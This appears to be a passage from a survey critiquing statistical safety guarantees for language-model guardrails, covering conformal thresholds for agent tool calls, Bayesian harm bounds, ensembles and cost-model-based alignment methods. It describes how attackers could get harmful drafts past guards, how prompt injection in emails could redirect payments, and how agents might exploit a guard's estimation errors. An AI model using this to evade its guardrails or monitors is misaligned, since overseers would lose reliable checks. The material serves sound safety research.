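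### Where could the radius come from?

Some papers derive the radius from the sample size or the confidence level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius so that the ambiguity set contains, with a stated probability, the distribution that produced the sample. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) removes the need to choose a radius by fixing it at 1/α, where α is the miscoverage level. At a level of 5%, the radius is 20, measured on a scale built from conformal scores. Both approaches help when a finite sample may be misleading, but neither gives a reason to expect next month's users to resemble this month's.

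Cauchois and colleagues instead look for the hardest subgroups in the labelled data, on the view that future data could shift at least as much as present data already vary. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Use part of the data to find features that go with large errors. For a guard, these might be language, topic or length.
2. In the rest, consider every subgroup along those features that makes up at least, say, 10% of cases, and find the margin that covers 95% of errors in the worst of them.
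3. Work out which radius would have given that margin.

If the worst subgroup needs a margin of 0.20, and that margin covers 98% of errors in the data as a whole, the two-outcome formula gives a KL radius of about 0.016. The researchers describe the approach as well motivated but heuristic. It can't account for kinds of prompts that are missing from the labelled data, and attackers look for such prompts.

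Even an operator who expects no change has a reason not to set the ambiguity set's radius at zero. One team rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other.

An operator could also use live traffic to measure the shift, since it is plentiful and needs no labels. The check in the running example blocks 6.7% of drafts. With about 56,000 drafts from each of two periods, a change of 0.3 percentage points in that share would be two standard errors, so a busy service could detect it within days. Such a change implies a total-variation distance of at least 0.003, the largest radius that the 0.5% budget allows.

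Unlabelled traffic can show that inputs or scores have changed, but not that drafts with a given score have become more or less likely to be harmful. Suppose users discover a wording that makes harmful drafts score below 0.1, and 400 such drafts replace 400 harmless ones with the same scores. The distribution of scores doesn't change, so the measured distance is zero, even though the share of drafts that are harmful and pass has risen from 0.2% to 0.6%.

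The measured distance is a lower bound on the true distance, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The measured distance can also cause false alarms, because more homework questions at the start of term may change the scores a great deal without adding any harm. Liu and colleagues rule out a gap between the measured and true distances by assuming that the chance of error for a given input stays fixed. This assumption is plausible when the same kinds of users ask about different topics, but much less so when people are trying to get past the guard.

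### Tool calls under measured shift

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these ideas on a language-model safety check. It studies AI agents that read untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, and then call tools. A call to a payment tool, for example, has separate fields for the account and the amount. Hidden instructions in an email could replace the account, and the paper counts a violation if the check lets the new value through.

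The check scores each field by how much closer it is to the untrusted text than to the user's request, and blocks fields with high scores. Conformal risk control sets a separate threshold for each role a field can have, such as the target of an action, a credential or ordinary content. A single limit on the violation rate across all fields could hide a higher rate among the dangerous ones. For example, targets make up about 12% of fields, so an overall violation rate of 1% could mean a rate of about 8% among targets.

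For a threshold calibrated on old data, the researchers state the total-variation bound:

violation rate in use ≤ budget + total variation between old and new data

They then added increasing amounts of noise to the scores and compared the observed rate with the bound. With a fixed threshold for each role, the observed rate began to exceed the 2% budget at a distance of about 0.41. The bound at that distance is 43%, about twenty times the observed rate. The gap is this wide because the bound covers the worst possible shift of that size, and this shift was mostly harmless.

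Based on this result, Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from new scores and recalibrating when it nears the point where the threshold fails. The evidence for this rule is weak. The correlation between distance and violations was 0.10 for the fixed role thresholds and 0.19 for a single threshold across roles, so distance explained between 1% and 4% of the variation. The paper also reports that the fixed role thresholds stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% throughout what appears to be the same noise test. Perhaps one result describes averages and the other individual runs, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

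Recalibration means collecting labelled examples from the new conditions and setting the thresholds again. The next table covers eight changes of model or attack, with a 2% budget for targets. "Worst" is the highest violation rate among the conditions, averaged over repeated runs.

| Thresholds | Conditions within budget, old thresholds | Worst, old thresholds | Conditions within budget, recalibrated | Worst, recalibrated |
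|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, one for each role | 100% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 0.8% |
| Fixed rule, one for each role | 100% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Conformal, one for all fields | 57.5% | 5.2% | | |

Separating the roles accounted for most of the difference. Recalibrating slightly worsened the results, probably because the old thresholds were stricter than necessary. But recalibrating restores the formal guarantee, which no longer applies once conditions change.

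Recalibrating the role thresholds clearly helped when attackers stopped using text that the check could match word for word. The score then ranked violations worse than chance, and a single threshold set on the old attacks let violations through in 4.8% of all target fields on average and up to 60% in the worst case. With such a poor score, recalibrated role thresholds kept the rate at or below 0.06% only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields, which made the agent nearly useless.

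The certificate also leaves out a good deal:

- It covers the values in fields. An agent that picks the wrong tool, skips a step, acts in the wrong order or leaks information through a low-risk field can still satisfy it.
- It counts violations among all fields, including those nobody attacked. In the benchmark, attackers targeted about nine in ten target fields. If they targeted only one in a hundred, every attack could succeed and the rate would still be within a 2% budget. The researchers describe a version that uses only attacked fields and avoids this.
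- Credentials were too rare to certify separately. A 1% limit with 95% confidence needs about 300 examples, and the six models together supplied about 91. Credentials therefore share a certificate with targets and commands, and an average over the three could hide a high rate for credentials.
- The confidence bounds treat fields as independent, although one task can produce several fields of the same kind.

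The experiments replayed recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025. In real use, a blocked agent might try another route, which a replay can't show.

### How much of this has anyone tried on language models?

Rahman and colleagues tested thresholds on real agent traces under shift, but they used total variation to explain the results, not to set a margin. The question-answering audit in *Certify or Refuse* involved a formal guarantee under shift and ended in refusal, but it concerned wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

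Ambiguity sets have been used for longer in training. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train language models against the worst case in Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared sets, to allow for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Their models did better than the alternatives on mixtures of preferences that training hadn't included. This result is evidence about average performance after training, but it doesn't bound how often a finished model's replies break a limit.

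For a guard that scores chatbot replies for harm, every use of an ambiguity set described here is still a proposal. Researchers tested the methods on vehicles, images and small networks, where distance has a clearer meaning and they often knew the size of the shift.

The study of nine guard models found that a guard's calibration can get much worse when a different chatbot writes the replies. A team could easily test a robust margin against this change by setting the margin on one chatbot's replies, with the radius chosen by one of the methods above, and counting violations among another chatbot's replies. If the margin failed under such an ordinary change, an operator would have little reason to trust it against users who are searching for the guard's mistakes.

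## What if nobody knows which model of harm is right?

Suppose a chatbot drafts a script that searches a computer network for weak points. The harm from releasing it depends on who asks for such scripts, and the operator's data may be consistent with several answers. Nearly everyone who asks may be testing their own network, a few may be intruders, or a criminal group may have passed this exact request around, so that three in ten people who send it will break into something.

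Each account is a *theory* that gives a probability of harm to every output and a probability to everything the operator has observed so far. Unlike the distributions in a distance-based ambiguity set, rival theories can be far apart and still fit the same data. Under Bayes' rule, a theory's *posterior* (its probability given the data) is proportional to its *prior* (its probability beforehand) times the probability it gave to the data.

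| Theory | Probability of harm | Posterior early on | Posterior after more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing their own networks | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.745 |
| A few intruders | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Criminal group | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

With a limit of 0.02, the decision depends on how the operator combines the theories.

- Averaging multiplies each probability of harm by its posterior and adds the results. This gives 0.018 early on and 0.005 later, so the draft passes both times.
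- A cautious operator takes the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible. If all three count as plausible, the value is 0.3 and the check blocks the draft.
- An operator can also require agreement. Two of the three theories put the harm below 0.02, so a majority vote releases the draft. Requiring all three to agree is the same as taking the highest value.

The average, 1.8%, is the right number for a single bet if the posteriors are right. Over thousands of these scripts, though, the share that does harm will be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, depending on which model is right.

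### Sets of probabilities in decision theory

Decision theorists studied the cautious rule long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for a person who can't settle on one probability distribution. Someone who follows the axioms acts as if they had a set of distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected value over the set. For a release decision, that means judging the draft by the model of harm under which releasing it has the lowest expected value.

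The statistician Peter Walley developed a related approach in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. It gives every event a lower and an upper probability, here 0.001 and 0.3. When one option is better under some distributions in the set and worse under others, Walley's approach can leave the choice open, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule always ranks the options. A guardrail must act on each draft, so it needs a ranking or a default such as abstention.

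Neither approach specifies which theories belong in the set. The choice matters because somebody can always invent a theory under which a given output is disastrous, and a check that includes every such theory would block every output.

### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior to decide which theories to take seriously. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the committee votes, that member may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate can't be below the true probability. Real theories are not equally plausible, so they weight them by their posteriors.

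For each draft, the paper's simplest rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Early on, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.015. The largest belongs to the criminal-group theory, so the bound is 0.3. After more data, the third product falls to 0.0015 and the other two stay the same. The intruder theory now has the largest product, so the bound drops to 0.01 and the draft passes.

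The change is abrupt. When the intruder theory's posterior is 0.25, the switch happens as soon as the criminal-group theory's posterior falls below 0.0083. If the criminal-group theory is true, the bound is then too low by a factor of 30.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory had some prior weight. The posterior of the true theory then tends towards 1, so after some number of observations N it is larger than any other theory's. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm than the true one, so the bound holds. But N depends on the true theory and on the particular data, so an operator can't tell whether the data have reached N, and can't use the proof to guarantee any particular check.

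The rule can also be less cautious than averaging. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.5 and predicts harm of 0.01, while a hundred slightly different theories have posteriors of 0.005 each and all predict harm of 0.9. The product of posterior and harm is 0.005 for the first theory and 0.0045 for each of the others, so the rule uses the first theory's harm estimate of 0.01, while the average is 0.455.

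### When the data are not independent

A chatbot's observations are not independent, because the answers it releases affect what users ask next. For this case, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove a result with weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. The result holds at every step from the start, but only with probability 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ.

It rests on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The reasoning resembles that of the betting test described earlier. One divided by the true theory's posterior doesn't grow on average, so it has, for example, at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

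The operator can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is not too small and take the highest harm among them:

1. Rank the theories by posterior, highest first.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

The guarantee requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true theory. If each of the three theories began with a prior of one third and δ is 5%, α can be 0.016. Early on, the criminal-group theory has a posterior of 0.05, so it stays in and the bound is 0.3. Later its posterior is 0.005, so it drops out and the bound is 0.01, as with the simpler rule. But the operator now knows how often this can go wrong. If the criminal-group theory were true, its posterior would have at most a 1.5% chance of ever falling that low.

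If the operator had given that theory a prior of only 1%, α would have to be below 0.0005 for the theory to stay in both times. The operator doesn't know which theory is true, so in practice α has to be small enough for the least probable theory they want protection against.

A cruder version of the result divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example with equal priors, this bound is 0.9 early on and 0.15 later. If the true theory's prior were 1%, the early bound would be 30, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

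### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten random zeros and ones, and the machine has one hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a one. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start.

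The machine explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the best arm's expected reward. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. An agent that favours high rewards can make up to 25 pulls. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit. The researchers compared the guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

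One guardrail used the true theory, which would not be available in practice. It allowed almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many at a limit of 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Averaging over the theories also avoided explosions at low limits, but at higher limits explosions were frequent and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. The rule with the set of plausible theories depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α near 0, it blocked almost every pull, so the agent was safe but earned little. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The product rule was about as restrictive as the set rule with a very small α.

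This only weakly supports the cautious rules, because no setting was clearly better than averaging. The formal guarantee is also of little use at most values of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee is empty unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005.

In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes. When α was large, the estimates were too high far more often than the theorem required. But they were usually too low for arms with a true explosion risk of 0.5. Most of the overestimates came from safer arms, where overestimating helps least.

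### What the bound assumes

In the simulation, the true theory was one of 1,024, few enough for a computer to list them all and update their probabilities exactly. A guard for a chatbot can't list every possible theory or update the probabilities exactly, and the true theory may not be among those it considers.

The most basic assumption is that the true theory has a positive prior. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes this as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior". If the true theory is missing, the posterior for independent data settles on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. The paper suggests extending its convergence result this way, but the harm bound can still fail, because a theory can predict ordinary conversations extremely well and be badly wrong about a rare kind of reply that hardly affects its overall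 fit.

The theories must also be countable, meaning that one could in principle list them. A broad prior can easily meet this condition, but it makes the guarantee hard to use. If writing down a theory takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, a natural prior for it is 2^−1000. With δ at 5%, α would have to be below about 5 × 10^−303, and the plausible set would include practically everything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong, but they leave this as an open problem.

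The check also requires computing the posterior and then searching for the cautious theory each time the chatbot drafts a reply. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. Bengio argues that the approximation can improve with more computing power, without needing unlimited data, so safety could improve as AI gets stronger. That would be an advantage over methods that get worse with scale. However, the network would be another learned estimator with its own errors. The theorem doesn't cover an agent learning to exploit those errors, and the researchers themselves ask how to prevent it.

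More data may not settle what counts as harm either. Suppose one theory predicts that the recorded label is "harmful" whenever harm occurs, and another predicts it whenever reviewers notice harm. As long as reviewers notice all harm, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. If reviewers miss a case, the data favour the second theory, even though it is wrong. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until reviewers first miss a case. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with them.

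Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple theory might fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They do not establish a limit on how much useful activity such theories would block, though they suggest that a human mentor could rule some of them out by demonstrating safe behaviour.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound is part of a wider programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes what each output would cause, a *safety specification* states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the Bayesian proposal, the theories and their posteriors are the world model, the harm variable is the specification,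 and the upper bound serves as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5, and put learned Bayesian distributions over theories at Level 2, or Level 4 if they pass further checks. They rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10, and strong guarantees need at least Level 8. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at Level 9, while a method that converges only given unlimited time is at Level 6. The Bayesian bound seems to fit better at Level 6 until someone can measure the error in the approximate posterior. An ordinary guard tested on a standard benchmark would have no world model and a Level 2 verifier.

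"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" lists as a key challenge handling both Bayesian uncertainty, where every theory has a probability, and "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can assign one. For human behaviour, it suggests that the world model could list possible behaviours without probabilities and that the verifier should check the specification against every one. This applies to human behaviour the same worst-case caution that Gilboa and Schmeidler apply to theories.

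One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This reply is correct, but the resulting guarantee can be very weak. With ε at 0.5% and 200 steps, it is 37%. Someone also has to justify the 0.5% figure, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the same difficulty about assumptions in general.

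They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is somewhat convincing for scenarios where an AI takes control, but less so for a chatbot, because an attacker needs only one harmful reply and can keep trying without understanding why earlier attempts failed. Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

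### LawZero's later design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns to approximate Bayesian posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The nonprofit LawZero published the paper, by a team that Bengio led, in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case for the nonprofit's "Scientist AI".

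The guardrail in this design averages over theories instead of using the most cautious one. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains, and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by α or more (α here is a limit on added harm, unrelated to the α above). Suppose the average probability of harm from the network script is 0.018 if the system releases it and 0.001 if it doesn't, since users can find such scripts elsewhere. The log-odds then rise by about 2.9. Under the criminal-group theory, with the same 0.001 for abstaining, they would rise by about 6. With α at 4, averaging would release the script and the cautious rule would block it. The caution in this design comes from α, which the designers recommend setting low to allow for estimation error.

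Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might happen to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The probability of this is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot must get past the guardrail 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

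They don't rely on independence in the theorem, and a single fault could produce all 10,000 errors, as with the guard that underrates every draft containing slang. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly. The theorem covers harm that takes many coordinated mistakes, so it excludes the errors that matter most in the running example, where one wrong score is enough to release instructions for a poison. Misuse, adversarial prompts, and honest mistakes from too little data or computing power are also out of scope. Safety is relative to the posterior, so if the data don't reveal a hazard, an honest predictor won't either.

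### Agreement between models, and the errors they share

An operator who can't list theories can still train several models and see whether they agree. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee of this kind that doesn't require anyone to define harm. It compares the probabilities with which several chatbots would write the same reply:

1. Pick one of k chatbots at random and have it write a reply.
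2. Calculate the probability that each chatbot would have written exactly that reply.
3. Average the s smallest of these probabilities and divide by the average of all k. Release the reply with that probability.
4. Otherwise try again, up to R times, and then abstain.

For any definition of an unsafe reply, the chance of releasing one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest chatbots. Suppose there are three chatbots and s is 2. If one chatbot would write a certain harmful reply with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.0001, step 3 releases it with probability 0.001.

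In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. With R = 4, the method released no such picture and never abstained. This was an easy case because the bad source gave probability 1 to its own pictures. The test was also small, and zero failures in 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. Ordinary chatbots rarely give similar probabilities to the same long reply, so the method might abstain nearly always on free text. Kalai and colleagues also point out that some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If every chatbot would write the harmful reply, the method may release it.

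Models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

The same thing limits ensembles of reward models, which score the quality of replies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the second. If J models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth this many independent models:

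J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In Afrin and Shihab's data, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. If harm scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, averaging four such guards would cut the 5% margin from 0.033 to 0.027, whereas four independent guards would cut it to 0.016. Even a thousand guards with this correlation would cut it to about 0.025. The true correlation may be lower, because the study measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error that all the others share.

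The researchers also compared ways of combining five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics test problems, and the ensemble picked one answer per problem. Averaging the scores led to a correct choice on 10.0% of problems. Using the lowest score, which is equivalent to trusting the guard that reports the most harm, led to a correct choice on 10.8%, or one more problem. Using five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and made the winning scores less inflated.

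Taking the worst score in an ensemble protects against an error only if at least one member doesn't make it. Suppose five guards all give a draft a score of 0.05. The true probability of harm could be 0.05, or it could be 0.5 with all five guards making the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish such cases. Models trained on resampled versions of the same data, like the W-MICL ensemble for learned constraints, are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

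Finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A program could check the answers to the mathematics problems, and Afrin and Shihab used these checks to calculate an upper bound on the size of the ensemble's errors. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. No program can check a reply for true harm in the same way, so an operator would need people to label the replies.

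## Do guarantees shown on language models concern harm or a model of harm?

Determining whether a reply is truly harmful takes human judgement, which is slow and expensive, so most researchers who test safety guarantees on language models use a second model to label replies as harmful. The per-prompt method described earlier counted errors with an automatic verifier, and the chance-constrained fine-tuning experiments used a moderation classifier. A report that a guarantee held is therefore only as informative as the labels the experiment treated as correct.

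### Filtering candidates against labelled test data

Kim and colleagues designed a filter that can sit behind any AI model. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes several candidate actions or replies, and a safety classifier labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. The same classifier labels a stored set of examples whose true status is known.
3. The filter counts the classifier's verdicts pessimistically. A harmful example counts as passing if a change of up to ξ in the classifier's logits would let it pass. A harmless example counts as passing only if no such change would block it.
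4. The user supplies the share of cases that are harmful, and Bayes' rule gives an upper bound on the probability that a candidate labelled safe is really harmful. If the bound is below the user's threshold, the system picks one of those candidates. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as a refusal.

Step 3 is there because the classifier also trains on the stored examples, so its plain error counts would look too good.

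Suppose the stored set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless replies, and the classifier passes 5 of the harmful ones and 900 of the harmless ones. If 2% of replies are harmful, the plain calculation gives a 0.011% risk that a passing reply is harmful. Under the pessimistic count, 20 harmful and 850 harmless replies pass, and the risk rises to 0.048%, which still meets a threshold of 0.1%. (The formula also needs the number of harmful replies that pass regardless of the change in logits, here assumed to be 1.) If the harmful share were really 10%, the same pessimistic counts would give a risk of 0.26%, which is above the threshold.

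The guarantee therefore depends on the unsafe share, which the user has to know already. In a test on production planning, Kim and colleagues calculated this share from data that included the year they tested on, which a real operator couldn't do. For a simulated robot, their appendix lists unsafe shares of 85% to 97%, with the highest for the most cautious agent. The appendix probably has the safe and unsafe shares in the wrong order, which would make the unsafe shares 3% to 15%.

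By the theorem, the true pass rates lie between the optimistic and pessimistic counts if two conditions hold. First, any k of the n balls of radius ζ around the stored examples must together contain at least k/n of the probability. Second, any two inputs closer than ζ must have logits within ξ of each other.

The condition on the balls is hard to meet for text. Suppose a chatbot gives only two replies, each half the time, and a sample of 100 contains 51 of one and 49 of the other. The balls around the 51 copies need to contain 51% of the probability, but they contain only 50% unless they are big enough to reach the other reply. A larger sample doesn't help, because an exact tie becomes less likely as the sample grows. Kim and colleagues prove that ζ shrinks to zero with enough data, but only if the possible inputs form a connected region, which separate texts don't. They also say they treat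 ξ as a setting to tune and that its value may be smaller than the guarantee requires.

### Three collisions, and sixteen replies

The paper's best result is for the robot, which has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. It had 3 collisions in 10 million actions. Robots trained with PPO-Lag, a standard method that penalizes average safety violations, had 1,000 to 3,000 at the same level of reward. The simulator records every collision, so the experiment didn't need a learned judge. It also supplied 10 million labelled examples, half of them unsafe, at almost no cost.

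The default action for the robot was to slow down if it was moving fast and to stop if it was moving slowly. The framework's assumption of a safe default also affects one of the measurements: when Kim and colleagues calculated how often the constraint failed, they left out every step on which the robot took the default action. (The count of 3 collisions is a separate figure.)

In the language test, OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, wrote 16 candidate replies to each prompt. The labels came from the 7-billion-parameter cost model of the Safe RLHF project. The researchers used it in three places:

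- as the constraint when they trained OPT-1.3B;
- as the source of labels for the stored examples, of which there were 688,908;
- as the judge of the replies that the finished system returned.

By this measure, the share of harmful replies stayed below the chosen thresholds. The system did better than the same chatbot without a filter and about as well as an ordinary filter with a fully fine-tuned classifier.

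None of this can reveal errors in the cost model. Suppose 2% of drafts are truly harmful, and the cost model misses 30% of those and never raises a false alarm. A classifier that copied it perfectly would have a measured harm rate of zero. The system would still release the missed drafts, which make up 0.6% of all drafts and 0.61% of those released. That residual risk is above the 0.5% target in the running example.

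A second gap would remain even with perfect labels. In the language test, the bound describes a single candidate given the verdict on that candidate, but the system returns one candidate per prompt. Suppose that for 90 of 100 prompts, all 16 candidates are harmless and pass, while for the other 10, all 16 are harmful and one per prompt passes. Then 10 of the 1,450 candidates that pass are harmful (0.7%), but so are 10 of the 100 replies that users receive (10%). The selection problem arises again here, even though the system picks at random among the candidates that pass.

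### How the data requirement grows

Kim and colleagues also prove what they call the first scaling law in AI safety. To keep both kinds of classification error below α, the expected number of labelled examples is at most:

N = A × α^(−2d)

Here d is the number of input dimensions and A is a constant. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^(2d). For a 10-dimensional input, that factor is 2^20, or about a million. For a hidden state of 1,000 numbers, it is 2^2000, which has more than 600 digits.

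This is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be far lower. It also applies to building a nearly perfect classifier from scratch, which is harder than what most operators need to do. The amount of data needed to measure an existing guard's miss rate doesn't depend on the dimension, and 299 harmful drafts with no misses are still evidence of a rate below 1%.

Performance improved with more data in the experiments. But the researchers also set ξ in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so the robot's ξ fell from 10 with 10,000 examples to 0.01 with 10 million. Some of the improvement must come from the shrinking margin, and the results don't separate that effect from the effect of more data.

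### A confidence bound on the average cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents a method, HC-RLHF, that adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost score, the sample mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, below a limit. The finished model then answers a separate set of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. With m answers, the upper bound is:

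U = average score + t × (standard deviation) / √m

The value t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the confidence required. If U is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe in the proof.

For example, suppose 4,000 answers have an average score of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 3. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28 and U is −0.14, which is below the limit of 0, so the model passes.

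The theorem says that the method returns a model with an average cost above the limit at most 10% of the time. It assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution and that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test. "Cost" here means the output of the trained cost model. The quantity an operator cares about splits into two parts:

average true harm = average cost score + average error of the cost model

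The confidence bound covers only the sampling error in the first part. If the cost model scores these answers 0.3 too low on average, the true average in the example is +0.10, which is above the limit, and collecting more answers would only make the operator more confident in the wrong number. The cost model's errors are also likely to be too low, because training has already pushed the language model towards answers that the cost model scores low. New prompts protect against overfitting to the old prompts, but not against this bias.

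Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average allows a lot of harm. If 90% of answers score −2 and 10% score +8, the average is −1 and the language model passes.

The position of zero is a further problem. The cost model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the more harmful one, and it sets the probability that answer A is the more harmful to:

1 / (1 + exp(C(B) − C(A)))

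The training loss depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the training data equally well but turn a comfortable pass into a failure. The original Safe RLHF model was also trained with loss terms that used labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless, which put zero between the two groups. HC-RLHF omits those terms, so its limit of 0 doesn't correspond to a definite level of harm.

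The researchers used the cost model's scores to determine failures in all their tests of HC-RLHF. In 30 trials on a small model, with an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That result gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just enough to support the claim if the trials were independent, but they weren't entirely, because each one resampled the same data. The researchers also ran a single trial at each of five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, and ordinary Safe RLHF met the three loosest.

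The only evidence from outside the reward and cost models is GPT-4's comparison of answers from HC-RLHF and its predecessor to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the result modestly supports the claim that HC-RLHF is safer. This kind of comparison can't measure how often either model's answers are harmful.

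### What "almost surely safe" refers to

In probability theory, an event happens "almost surely" if its probability is one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase to InferenceGuard, a method that steers a chatbot's choice of words without retraining it.

The method gives each reply a harm budget, which was 10 in the experiments. A cost function assigns each token a harm score, and the system tracks how much of the budget is left. If the first three scores are 4, 3 and 5, the total is 12 and the reply has exceeded its budget. (The full version also discounts later scores.) The system then looks for the most helpful reply, with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget.

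The theorem follows almost directly from the penalty. If a method of generating replies had any chance of exceeding the cost limit, its expected penalty would be infinite. So if the best method has a finite expected penalty, its chance of exceeding the limit must be zero. This guarantee is stronger than HC-RLHF's because it covers every reply instead of the average. But it still concerns scores from a cost function that somebody has to provide, and it assumes that a reply within the limit exists for the prompt.

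Unlike the theorem, the working program uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one, so small risks become acceptable. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the harm budget adds only 1 to the expected penalty. The program also samples a limited number of continuations, keeps the best few, and may use a small trained network to predict their outcomes. This search is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The argument also requires harm scores that are never negative, because otherwise harmless text later in a reply could offset harmful text near the start. The Safe RLHF cost model, which Ji and colleagues used in the experiments, was trained to give harmless replies negative scores, so its output needs some adjustment before the argument applies.

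With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of replies stayed within the budget, and with Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, all of them did. These were the best safety rates of any method in the comparison. Yet about 9% of Alpaca-7B's replies exceeded the budget according to the same cost model that the guarantee refers to, so "almost surely" applies to the ideal solution and not to the program that was tested. Ji and colleagues leave users' attempts to trick the chatbot for future work.

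### Steering inside a learned boundary

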